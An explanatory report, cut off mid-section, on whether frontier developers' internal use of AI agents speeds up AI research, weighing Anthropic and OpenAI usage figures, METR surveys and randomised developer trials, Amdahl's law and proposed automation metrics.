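# Does using AI inside companies speed up the development of more capable AI?

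## How a company's use of AI could speed up AI development

AI research is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. People did all of this work for most of the field's history. In recent years, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) have used their own models, including unreleased ones, for a growing share of it. Companies in other industries pay to use the same technology, which helps fund the next generation of models. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, each improvement could help produce the next. Researchers disagree about how strong this feedback loop is, partly because they use the same name for different measurements.

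### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that are adjusted during training. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text and other data (pre-training). They then train it further on selected examples, ratings and tasks with checkable answers (post-training), and run it for users. These phases rely on many smaller experiments, mostly on test models that customers never use.

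The research institute Epoch AI tried to map all this work in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), named after a US government database of occupations. The paper divides the work into more than sixty tasks in six stages, which the website Envisioning lists as decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

Deciding means choosing which questions deserve people and compute, the processing power that AI runs on. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on the automation of AI research, describes how a researcher can have an insight, refine it for months, win over colleagues and persuade managers to grant compute for a test. A coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with limited human direction, can look things up and suggest options at this stage. The ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's pre-training researchers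 credited humans with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra, a September 2026 model, according to the news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial…* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with the company's agent, Codex.

Designing an experiment means turning an idea into a test by deciding what to vary, what to hold fixed and which result would count as success. Building it means producing the code, the datasets and the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error. Agents have helped most with this engineering work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that an employee of a frontier developer told a July 2025 workshop he had used internal tools to generate around a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made alone.

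The "run" stage covers monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the finished model available to users. Much of it is troubleshooting. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the company's model, Claude, access to the cluster, and it isolated the debugging setting at fault in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days of work. Analysis and communication come next. Somebody has to judge whether a result is real and tell colleagues about it, and agents can draft the charts and the memo. Epoch AI points out that automated researchers might not need the memo if they can share their findings in other ways.

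The usefulness of AI agents also varies within a stage of development, so "coding" seems too broad a category for predicting what they can take over. According to OpenAI figures for 2026 reported by Infobae, agents completed 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs on their own, but only 35 percent of training launches and 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for inference systems, the software that serves finished models.

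AI agents now do some of the implementation work, which used to take researchers the most time. Eight researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 said that forming hypotheses was quick and implementing them was slow, and they considered both crucial.

### Two routes from use to progress

Internal use, meaning a company's use of AI in its own work, can speed up AI development directly. A developer's models do part of its AI research, the research produces better training methods, and those methods produce better models. Economists measure these methods by their algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the compute needed halves, efficiency doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. The training compute needed to match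 one measure of its performance fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold each year.

Companies that use AI can also speed up its development indirectly, as customers. They bring developers revenue, which pays for compute, and they can provide data. This can happen even if the AI is no good at AI research. Revenue from a model that only answered customer-service questions could still fund a larger successor. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such effects already operate at the level of a single firm, though they expect the larger feedback loops through the whole economy to work more slowly.

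Compute connects these routes, and it has three uses. Training compute builds the final model. Experimental compute tests ideas during development. Inference compute runs finished models, whether for customers or for a developer's own research agents. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its 2024 research compute for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments. A developer with research agents but no spare chips would therefore have many ideas and few ways to test them. Revenue from customers can help pay for more chips.

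### Four measurements that people confuse

A company's AI use is the simplest thing to measure, for example by the share of code that models write (Anthropic put its own above 80 percent in May 2026) or by spending on agents. Heavy use alone is weak evidence of faster development, because staff may discard the output or spend the time they saved on checking it. Some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" that needed close review before anyone could scale it up.

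A separate question is how much more work gets done with AI, which is usually called uplift. A team with an uplift of 2x produces twice as much with AI as without it. But work is hard to count. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened. The fixes are an enormous gain if they are valued at what a human would have cost, but they may be worth far less to the company's research.

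The speed of research, meaning how much sooner the same discoveries arrive, depends on more than labour. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as a benefit equal to having a company's employees work five times faster, but notes that research might not necessarily go five times faster as a result. The employees would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

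Finally, one can measure how fast capability rises, and there are two common measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, into one score per model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 of them. Both measures favour tasks that someone can score. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which suits such a test, with coordinating five projects across a million lines of code, which has no clear criterion for success.

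Faster research speeds up capability gains only if enough improvements remain to be found. The Hyperdimensional essay starts with a figure from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of about 400 percent a year in efficiency gains at a single developer, and considers the effect of a much larger automated workforce. If the number of researchers grows tenfold and discoveries grow in proportion, the figure becomes 4,000 percent. If the human staff had already found most of the practical improvements, it might reach only 800 percent, or even 480. Faster capability gains also don't prove that AI sped up research, because they can come from a developer buying more training compute.

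METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's version of the ECI had meanwhile risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. METR regarded the ratings, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence, and noted that individual gains do not equal acceleration of the company, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA…* (2026) reported. The true individual gain may be well below 12 times, so part of the gap between the two figures may come from overstated ratings rather than from productivity gains that failed to speed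 up model development.

### Amdahl's law

Part of the loss between faster work and faster research is a matter of arithmetic. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the speed-up of a whole process when only one part of it gets faster. If that part takes a share *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Suppose that coding takes 40 percent of a research project and agents make it 8 times as fast. The other 60 percent takes as long as before, and the coding shrinks from 40 percent of the old total to 5. The project now needs 65 percent of its former time, so it goes 1/(0.6 + 0.4/8), or about 1.5, times as fast. Even instant coding would only bring the figure to 1/0.6, about 1.7. The remaining steps have become the bottleneck, the part that limits the pace however fast the others go.

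The speedup depends heavily on the share of project time spent on coding. If coding had taken 80 percent of the time, the same eightfold gain would make the project 3.3 times as fast, and faster coding alone could never make it more than 5 times as fast. Bottlenecks also move, as Anthropic found when Claude's output grew and human review of code became a new one.

Anthropic's best-known statistic is that its typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This figure can't go straight into the formula, because it measures the volume of code rather than the speed of coding. In the example above, a team that finishes 1.5 times as many projects of the old kind also produces only 1.5 times as much code. An eightfold increase means that researchers also took up work that needs more code, or that the code grew longer for the same result. Anthropic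 says the figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, generously assumed that each new line is as good and as concise as the old ones, and found that all the standard economic models he tried then imply an uplift above 2x for Anthropic's researchers. He presents this as his own opinion, with which others at METR disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality.

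### What "recursive self-improvement" means

The idea of the loop long predates coding agents. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human intellectual activity. He argued that, since designing machines is one such activity, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes this passage and credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the later name, recursive self-improvement.

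Authors now use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill classified uses of the term in a note for METR. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy count any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, requires each gain to strengthen the capacity to produce further gains, which rules out merely optimising a system repeatedly. Anthropic has the narrowest definition, which requires a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Recursive self-improvement has been under way for years under the loosest of these definitions, but Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it had not yet arrived under the company's own definition.

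Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term and ask whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI's own contribution is enough to keep progress speeding up while human labour, compute and other outside inputs stay fixed. A developer that goes faster because it doubled its staff and chips does not meet this test. This question also separates the full automation of research from accelerating progress, which Good treated as one thing. Progress at a fully automated laboratory could slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas grew faster than the machines' ability to find them. Progress could also accelerate while people still do part of the research, provided that each gain in capability raises research output by enough.

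### Two expert readings

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop for people from frontier developers, government, academia and civil society. Toner and colleagues found that AI's growing role in research can be interpreted in two ways. Some observers see it as the first stage of the loop that Good described, with full automation to follow. Others see it as an extension of ordinary software tools, comparable to the move from machine code to modern programming languages or from paper to spreadsheets.

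The participants often misunderstood each other because they pictured automation differently. In one picture, a productivity gain of perhaps 20 percent grows to tenfold and then a thousandfold as AI takes over more tasks and overcomes each bottleneck in turn. In a more pessimistic version, automation spreads just as widely, but the research yields too little to keep the gains compounding. Others expected AI to write the code and run the experiments while people still devise the research programmes, which would limit the overall speedup (Amdahl's law). In the "expanding pie" picture, each round of automation exposes new kinds of work that only people can do, so progress could be very fast with humans still at the centre of it.

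How much a company's use of AI could speed up AI development depends largely on whether the tasks AI has taken over so far resemble the ones that remain. Those who expect rapid automation point to the rising share of tasks that AI can do, each of which helps to automate the next. Skeptics reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so quick progress through them only means reaching the harder tasks sooner. Both sides can also fit the same evidence to their views. When 2025 models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics could see a limit of general intelligence, while others could blame the software around the model and expect better tools to fix it soon. Toner and colleagues conclude that as long as no major bottleneck has appeared, it is difficult to know whether there is none or whether research has not reached it yet.

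## What AI companies and their staff report

Much of the evidence on internal use comes from AI developers' own records, because only they can count how much code their models write, how long their agents run and how often a researcher has to step in. But developers sell these models, choose which figures to publish and sometimes have a model do the measuring, so it matters how they arrived at each number.

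### Code and coding sessions at Anthropic

Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026, Claude's share had passed 80 percent. Company leaders have publicly estimated 90 percent or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code, while the 80 percent figure covers only lines merged to production. Anthropic considers 80 percent conservative because its attribution system misses some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person typed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google figure that AI generates 50 percent of the company's new code.

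The share of code credited to Claude is a poor measure of how much human work it has replaced. If engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four lines for each of theirs, Claude's share would be 80 percent and the codebase would grow five times as fast. Anthropic's output per engineer has grown even more, to eight times its 2024 level. With an 80 percent share for Claude, the remaining lines would come to 1.6 times the old output, so they may have increased too. Claude or other software actually wrote some of those lines, so engineers aren't necessarily typing more than they used to. Still, most of Claude's code must have come on top of the old volume.

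The timing suggests that Claude caused the increase. Lines of code per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, rose in 2025 when Claude began to run code itself, and rose faster in 2026 when models began to work alone for longer. Anthropic also says it doesn't reward employees for writing more lines, so they have one less reason to pad their code. It still thinks the eightfold figure overstates the productivity gain. The baseline is also a little unclear, because Anthropic compares the figure with 2024 in one passage and with 2021–2025 in another, and the two differ because output was already rising in 2025.

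Anthropic has two kinds of evidence on the quality of the code. One is the success rate of Claude Code sessions. A Claude model judged a session successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The model could miss faults that surface weeks later, and users who check less will also correct less. Anthropic warns that changes in the mix of tasks can move the rate in the short term, though that seems unlikely to explain such a large rise.

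The other evidence is staff opinion. Many of them think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, but they don't all agree.

Human review is now a bottleneck, so Anthropic also has an automated Claude reviewer read proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that human engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai, its website for users. A similar bottleneck has appeared outside engineering, where employees working with Claude produce far more ideas, tools and proposals than the company can pursue.

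### Anthropic's automation index

Code is only one part of AI research, so in September 2026 Anthropic tried to rate the rest too. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a prototype index of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. It then rated the tasks on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from automation level 0 (AL0), where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement.

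The upper half of the scale is the most relevant here. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task while a person directs it closely. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would notice a problem, decide what work it required, and develop, test and deploy a solution on its own.

Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the August work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. Subtracting the share Claude led leaves at least 64 percent at AL3, where a person still gives close direction.

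Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method across developers. A lenient rater would raise the result in every month, so leniency alone wouldn't produce a rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent. But it could exaggerate the rise if many tasks were close to the line between AL3 and AL4 and small improvements carried them across.

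Another difficulty is that the index can rise without Claude taking over any existing work. Suppose a team has 100 tasks and Claude leads none of them. The team then gives Claude 35 new tasks that nobody would have bothered with before, such as building small tools and clearing up old code. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26 percent, and people still do everything they did before. Something similar happens at Anthropic, which reports that employees use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs. This extra work presumably explains only part of the increase, but the index alone can't show how much.

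The result also depends on how much weight each task gets. Choosing which architecture to train next may take a few meetings, while debugging the training code takes weeks. An index weighted by working time would barely reflect that choice, even if the model's success depended on it. According to Anthropic, the largest remaining gap between Claude and its researchers is in choosing goals. Claude could therefore lead the work that takes up a large share of the hours, but make a much smaller share of the decisions that determine how fast development goes.

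### OpenAI's usage records

OpenAI aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached this goal, by its own measurements. The evidence comes mostly from usage records, which cover most but not all agent use. "Researcher" in this evidence means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

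At the start of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, or about $150,000 over a year of 250 working days, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000 a day. OpenAI calculated these amounts at the prices it charges outside customers, so its own costs are probably lower. But the inference still takes up chips that could run experiments or serve customers, so the company presumably thinks it is worthwhile. OpenAI has good information for making that judgement, but the usage figures don't measure how much value it gets.

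OpenAI also compared the running time of its agents with the working time of its staff. The agents' total was lower until June 2026. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, or roughly 25 hours for each eight-hour day. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly interprets this as how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent can spend an hour on an approach that a person would have dropped after five minutes. It can also finish in an hour what would take a person all day, so the ratio could overstate or understate how many people the agents could replace.

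The number of experiments is a more direct measure of research. In August 2026, the number per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025, and it had risen along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. But OpenAI's compute also grew a lot over that period, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments without any help from agents. The record also came in a month when OpenAI was restricting work on its most advanced model and researchers were moving some of their compute to other models. A simple count treats those substitute experiments as equal to the ones they replaced.

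OpenAI also reports that researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they used to ask other teams for technical support. The company knows of no other human-run channel where those questions have gone instead. Several teams that held office hours for people with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them. This is limited but fairly good evidence, because nobody was trying to raise or lower the number of questions, and waiting for a colleague to fix an experiment delays research. OpenAI gives no estimate of the time saved.

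OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced into Epoch AI's six stages of research work. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category at the start of the year, and technical help and monitoring of training runs then grew notably. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the text. Planning takes few words, so its share understates its importance, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

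OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July across several levels of difficulty, but people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 76 percent, because Anthropic counted a session as a success only if it needed no correction, while OpenAI also counted successes that involved human help. The companies also sorted tasks differently, Anthropic by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long they would take a person.

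OpenAI says its findings fit many employees' impression that agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress". But it expects overall progress to grow more slowly than these metrics because of the remaining bottlenecks.

### Asking people how much AI helps them

Usage records don't measure what employees would have achieved without AI. The easiest way to estimate this is to ask them. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people from across its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with having no AI models, counting only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought through the details of the question.

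METR ran a more detailed survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It asked separately about speed (how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI) and value (how much more their work was worth to them, their team or their managers). The median reported gain in speed was 3x. METR asked three questions about value, and the median answers ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

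A researcher's answer can depend on what she counts. Suppose she used to spend a 40-hour week on one analysis, and with an agent she finishes it in 20 hours. She has no second analysis waiting, so she spends the other 20 hours on an interactive dashboard that would have taken her 100 hours by hand and is worth a tenth as much as the analysis. If she counts everything she did, she completed work that would have taken 140 hours by hand in 40 hours, a gain of 3.5x. If she counts only the analysis, which she would have done anyway, the gain is 2x. If she counts the value of her week's work, the gain is 1.1x. She could honestly give any of these answers, but only the last is close to her contribution to the project.

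Anthropic worded its surveys to get answers like the 2x in this example. METR guesses that respondents may still think of all the tasks they now do with AI, which would inflate their answers. The difference in wording could also explain much of the apparent gap between the two surveys. Anthropic's 4x is twice the top of METR's range for value but not far above METR's 3x for speed. Some of the remaining difference may be real, because Anthropic's staff had a very capable model and an employer that encourages its use.

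METR's three questions on value let it check whether people's answers were consistent. One asked how many months the respondent would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI. Another asked what fraction of that value they would have delivered without AI, so somebody who answered "two months" to the first question should have answered "half" to the second. Respondents' answers often didn't match in this way. The third asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would need to replace them. METR expected higher numbers for this question, because several people can't divide one person's work perfectly, but found no clear sign of them. Answers to the three questions correlated moderately, and METR removed only 10 of the original 359 respondents for poor data. People seem to have a roughly stable impression of their own uplift, though it may be wrong.

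Several findings suggest that people overestimate their gains from AI. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know that result well, reported the lowest gains in value of any group in the new survey. METR also looked closely at the seven respondents who reported gains in value of 10x or more in at least two answers. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. For another, the agents seemed to be doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was in speed or volume rather than value.

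The sample is another weakness. METR found participants through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its staff's professional networks. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. About 70 percent of participants received payment, averaging $200, which may also have attracted some less enthusiastic people. Half of participants regularly used Claude Code.

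The survey is probably more reliable on the direction of change than on its size. In answer to the same question about each year, the median respondent estimated an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027. However, respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory, and people who know that the tools have improved may adjust their memories to match. METR would like to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

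For surveys inside AI companies, METR recommends asking about value, and preferably asking managers or productivity researchers rather than individual contributors. It expects managers to give better-grounded answers because they already have to decide whether spending on AI is worthwhile.

### When Anthropic used a staff survey to rule out risk

Employees may overstate how much AI does for them when their company asks about productivity, and understate it when the company asks whether a model has become dangerously capable. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on the second kind of question. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing an entry-level researcher at the company. It treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low.

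Anthropic based its claim mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It had few other tests to rely on, because its models had already reached the top of most of its evaluations of autonomous work. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined the survey in detail, with access to the questions and some other unpublished material.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance near zero had to choose the same answer as someone who put it at 45 percent. Even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, their answers could not have shown that the risk was very low.

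Five of the 16 participants at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. However, one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR also pointed out that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, and that Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

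The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Its introduction told employees that their answers would be one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher tier in Anthropic's safety rules. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording a minor problem compared with the missing answer options and the general difficulty of getting calibrated estimates, particularly about the limits of a model that respondents had not used for long.

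METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, mostly because of its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been in public use for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. Anthropic could veto publication of the review, which somewhat limits the review's independence, but Anthropic requested no redactions.

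One of METR's objections goes beyond the survey. Anthropic had looked for a model that could fully automate research, but a company that tests only for this could miss a large speedup that happens well before full automation. If AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still speed up enormously.

### Most figures concern use or output

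The table below sorts the figures by the four measurements introduced earlier: use, output, research speed and capability growth.

| Figure | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 percent of merged code from Claude (Anthropic) | Use | Much of the code may be additional |
| 50 percent of new code from AI (Google) | Use | Same |
| Claude leads 26 percent of AI research (Anthropic) | Use | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
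| 600 dollars of inference a day, 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Use | Says nothing about results |
| 76 percent success on open-ended tasks (Anthropic) | Quality of output | Claude was the judge |
| 8 times as much code per engineer (Anthropic) | Output | Counts lines, whatever their worth |
| Record number of experiments per researcher (OpenAI) | Output | Compute grew as well |
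| Fewer requests for technical help (OpenAI) | Output, indirectly | No estimate of time saved |
| About 4x in a poll of research staff (Anthropic) | Output, self-reported | Respondents may count tasks of little value |
| 1.4x to 2x in value (METR) | Output, self-reported | Few of the people emailed took part |

No figure in the table measures the speed of research or the growth of capability. The closest evidence on speed is Anthropic's own estimate in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company wrote that AI assistance made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the research was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Although this is not a measurement, it is informative because Anthropic's research staff had given a median uplift of about 4x five months earlier.

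Amdahl's law shows that the two estimates can both be true. If AI makes work that took up a share *p* of a project's original duration 4 times as fast, the project takes 1 − 0.75*p* of its original time. That is more than half whenever *p* is below two-thirds. So if more than a third of the time went on something AI did not speed up, such as waiting for experiments to finish, staff could work 4 times as fast and research would still go less than twice as fast. The poll's estimate may also have been too high. The published figures don't show which explanation accounts for more of the gap. This matters a lot for the future because better models could shorten the remaining human work but would not by themselves produce more chips for experiments.

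### Better metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, several of them at the research organisation GovAI, proposed fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Many concern human oversight of AI. The others could help link the use of AI to the speed of AI development, though Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is good enough and that the metrics work best together.

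The most useful addition would probably be a record of how researchers spend their time. Software would sort their activities into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings, directing agents and reviewing the agents' output, and the company would report the average shares over time. A large shift from doing research to directing AI would be strong evidence of automation. Anyone applying Amdahl's law could also use these shares of working time, which they now have to guess. The record would miss thinking people do away from a screen, and employees might reasonably object to such close monitoring.

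To assess the quality of AI's output, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies examine random samples of code changes, analyses and training logs, and record whether a person reviewed each item, what defects it had and when someone found them. These records could help determine how much of Anthropic's eightfold increase in code is good code. Compiling them would take considerable effort, because people and agents often write parts of the same file, and because existing checks may catch human mistakes more reliably than AI mistakes.

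A company's spending could also show whether AI is automating its research. If agents take over work from employees, a growing share of the company's compute should go to running models internally, and compute should make up a growing share of the research budget. Neither trend would be conclusive alone. A developer that spends 4 billion dollars on compute and 1 billion on staff has a compute share of 80 percent. If it raises its compute spending to 9 billion, the share becomes 90 percent, whether the added compute goes to research agents or to one very large training run. To tell the difference, an outsider would also need to know what share of compute goes to running models internally.

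The number of researchers is easy to count but hard to interpret. It might fall as agents take over researchers' tasks. But Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because AI makes each person more productive. Companies may therefore keep hiring for as long as some of the work still needs people.

The metric closest to AI progress itself is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Large, sustained gains are one expected result of faster research, but a company could not simply credit them to its AI agents, because some ideas save more compute at a larger scale. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older type of network called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A company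 could therefore record a growing efficiency gain from an idea it already had, just by buying more chips.

Chan and colleagues think that companies could fairly easily report their headcount, how they distribute compute and what share of spending goes to it, since they already hold most of the data. Time records would require new software. Some of the numbers are commercially sensitive, so the researchers suggest that companies disclose these to outside auditors or report them confidentially to governments, possibly with only industry-wide totals made public.

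METR's assessment of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 came close to such an audit. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even researchers at both organisations who had seen it remained unsure what to make of it.

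## What controlled studies and field data show

People at AI companies can't observe how much they would have produced without AI, so researchers have estimated the difference in other ways. METR randomly withheld AI from software developers. Other groups tracked developers' output before and after they started using AI, or gave research tasks to agents working alone and compared their results with people's. Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software or small test models, so it is not always clear how well it applies to frontier AI companies.

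### METR's trials with experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first trial, which used tools that are now long out of date. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and help to improve. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could choose any tool, and most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

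The trial measured only how long a given task took. The developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting a job into several small ones or by writing longer code for the same result.

Across 246 tasks, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of almost 40 percent.

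The slowdown is imprecisely estimated, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent, and may be specific to this setting. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards. The developers already knew the projects very well, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. METR (2025) considered it a much more robust finding that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. This is a good reason to discount staff estimates such as the 4x from Anthropic's poll, but we don't know by how much, because the error may be different with today's tools.

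METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results the following February. By the time of this trial, many open-source developers were using coding agents. The ten people who had also been in the first trial took 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. The 47 new recruits took 4 percent less, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

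METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk doing by hand. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. If he had one such task and five others that took 2 hours each with or without AI, using AI would cut the total from 30 hours to 12. But METR would measure no effect if he submitted only the other five.

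METR had also lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while their agents ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken. Some were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier and that its new estimates are likely too low, but it considers the data very weak evidence of the size of the increase. This kind of experiment should become less reliable as the tools improve, because the people who rely most on AI are the least willing to give it up for half their work. METR is considering shorter, better-paid experiments. It could also assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or none, which would stop people from holding back individual tasks but make heavy users even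 harder to recruit.

### A company that set out to double its output

A company's own records avoid some of these problems because they cover everyone's work, including that of people who wouldn't volunteer for a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineering productivity within twelve months using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code that colleagues can review before it is merged.

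The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

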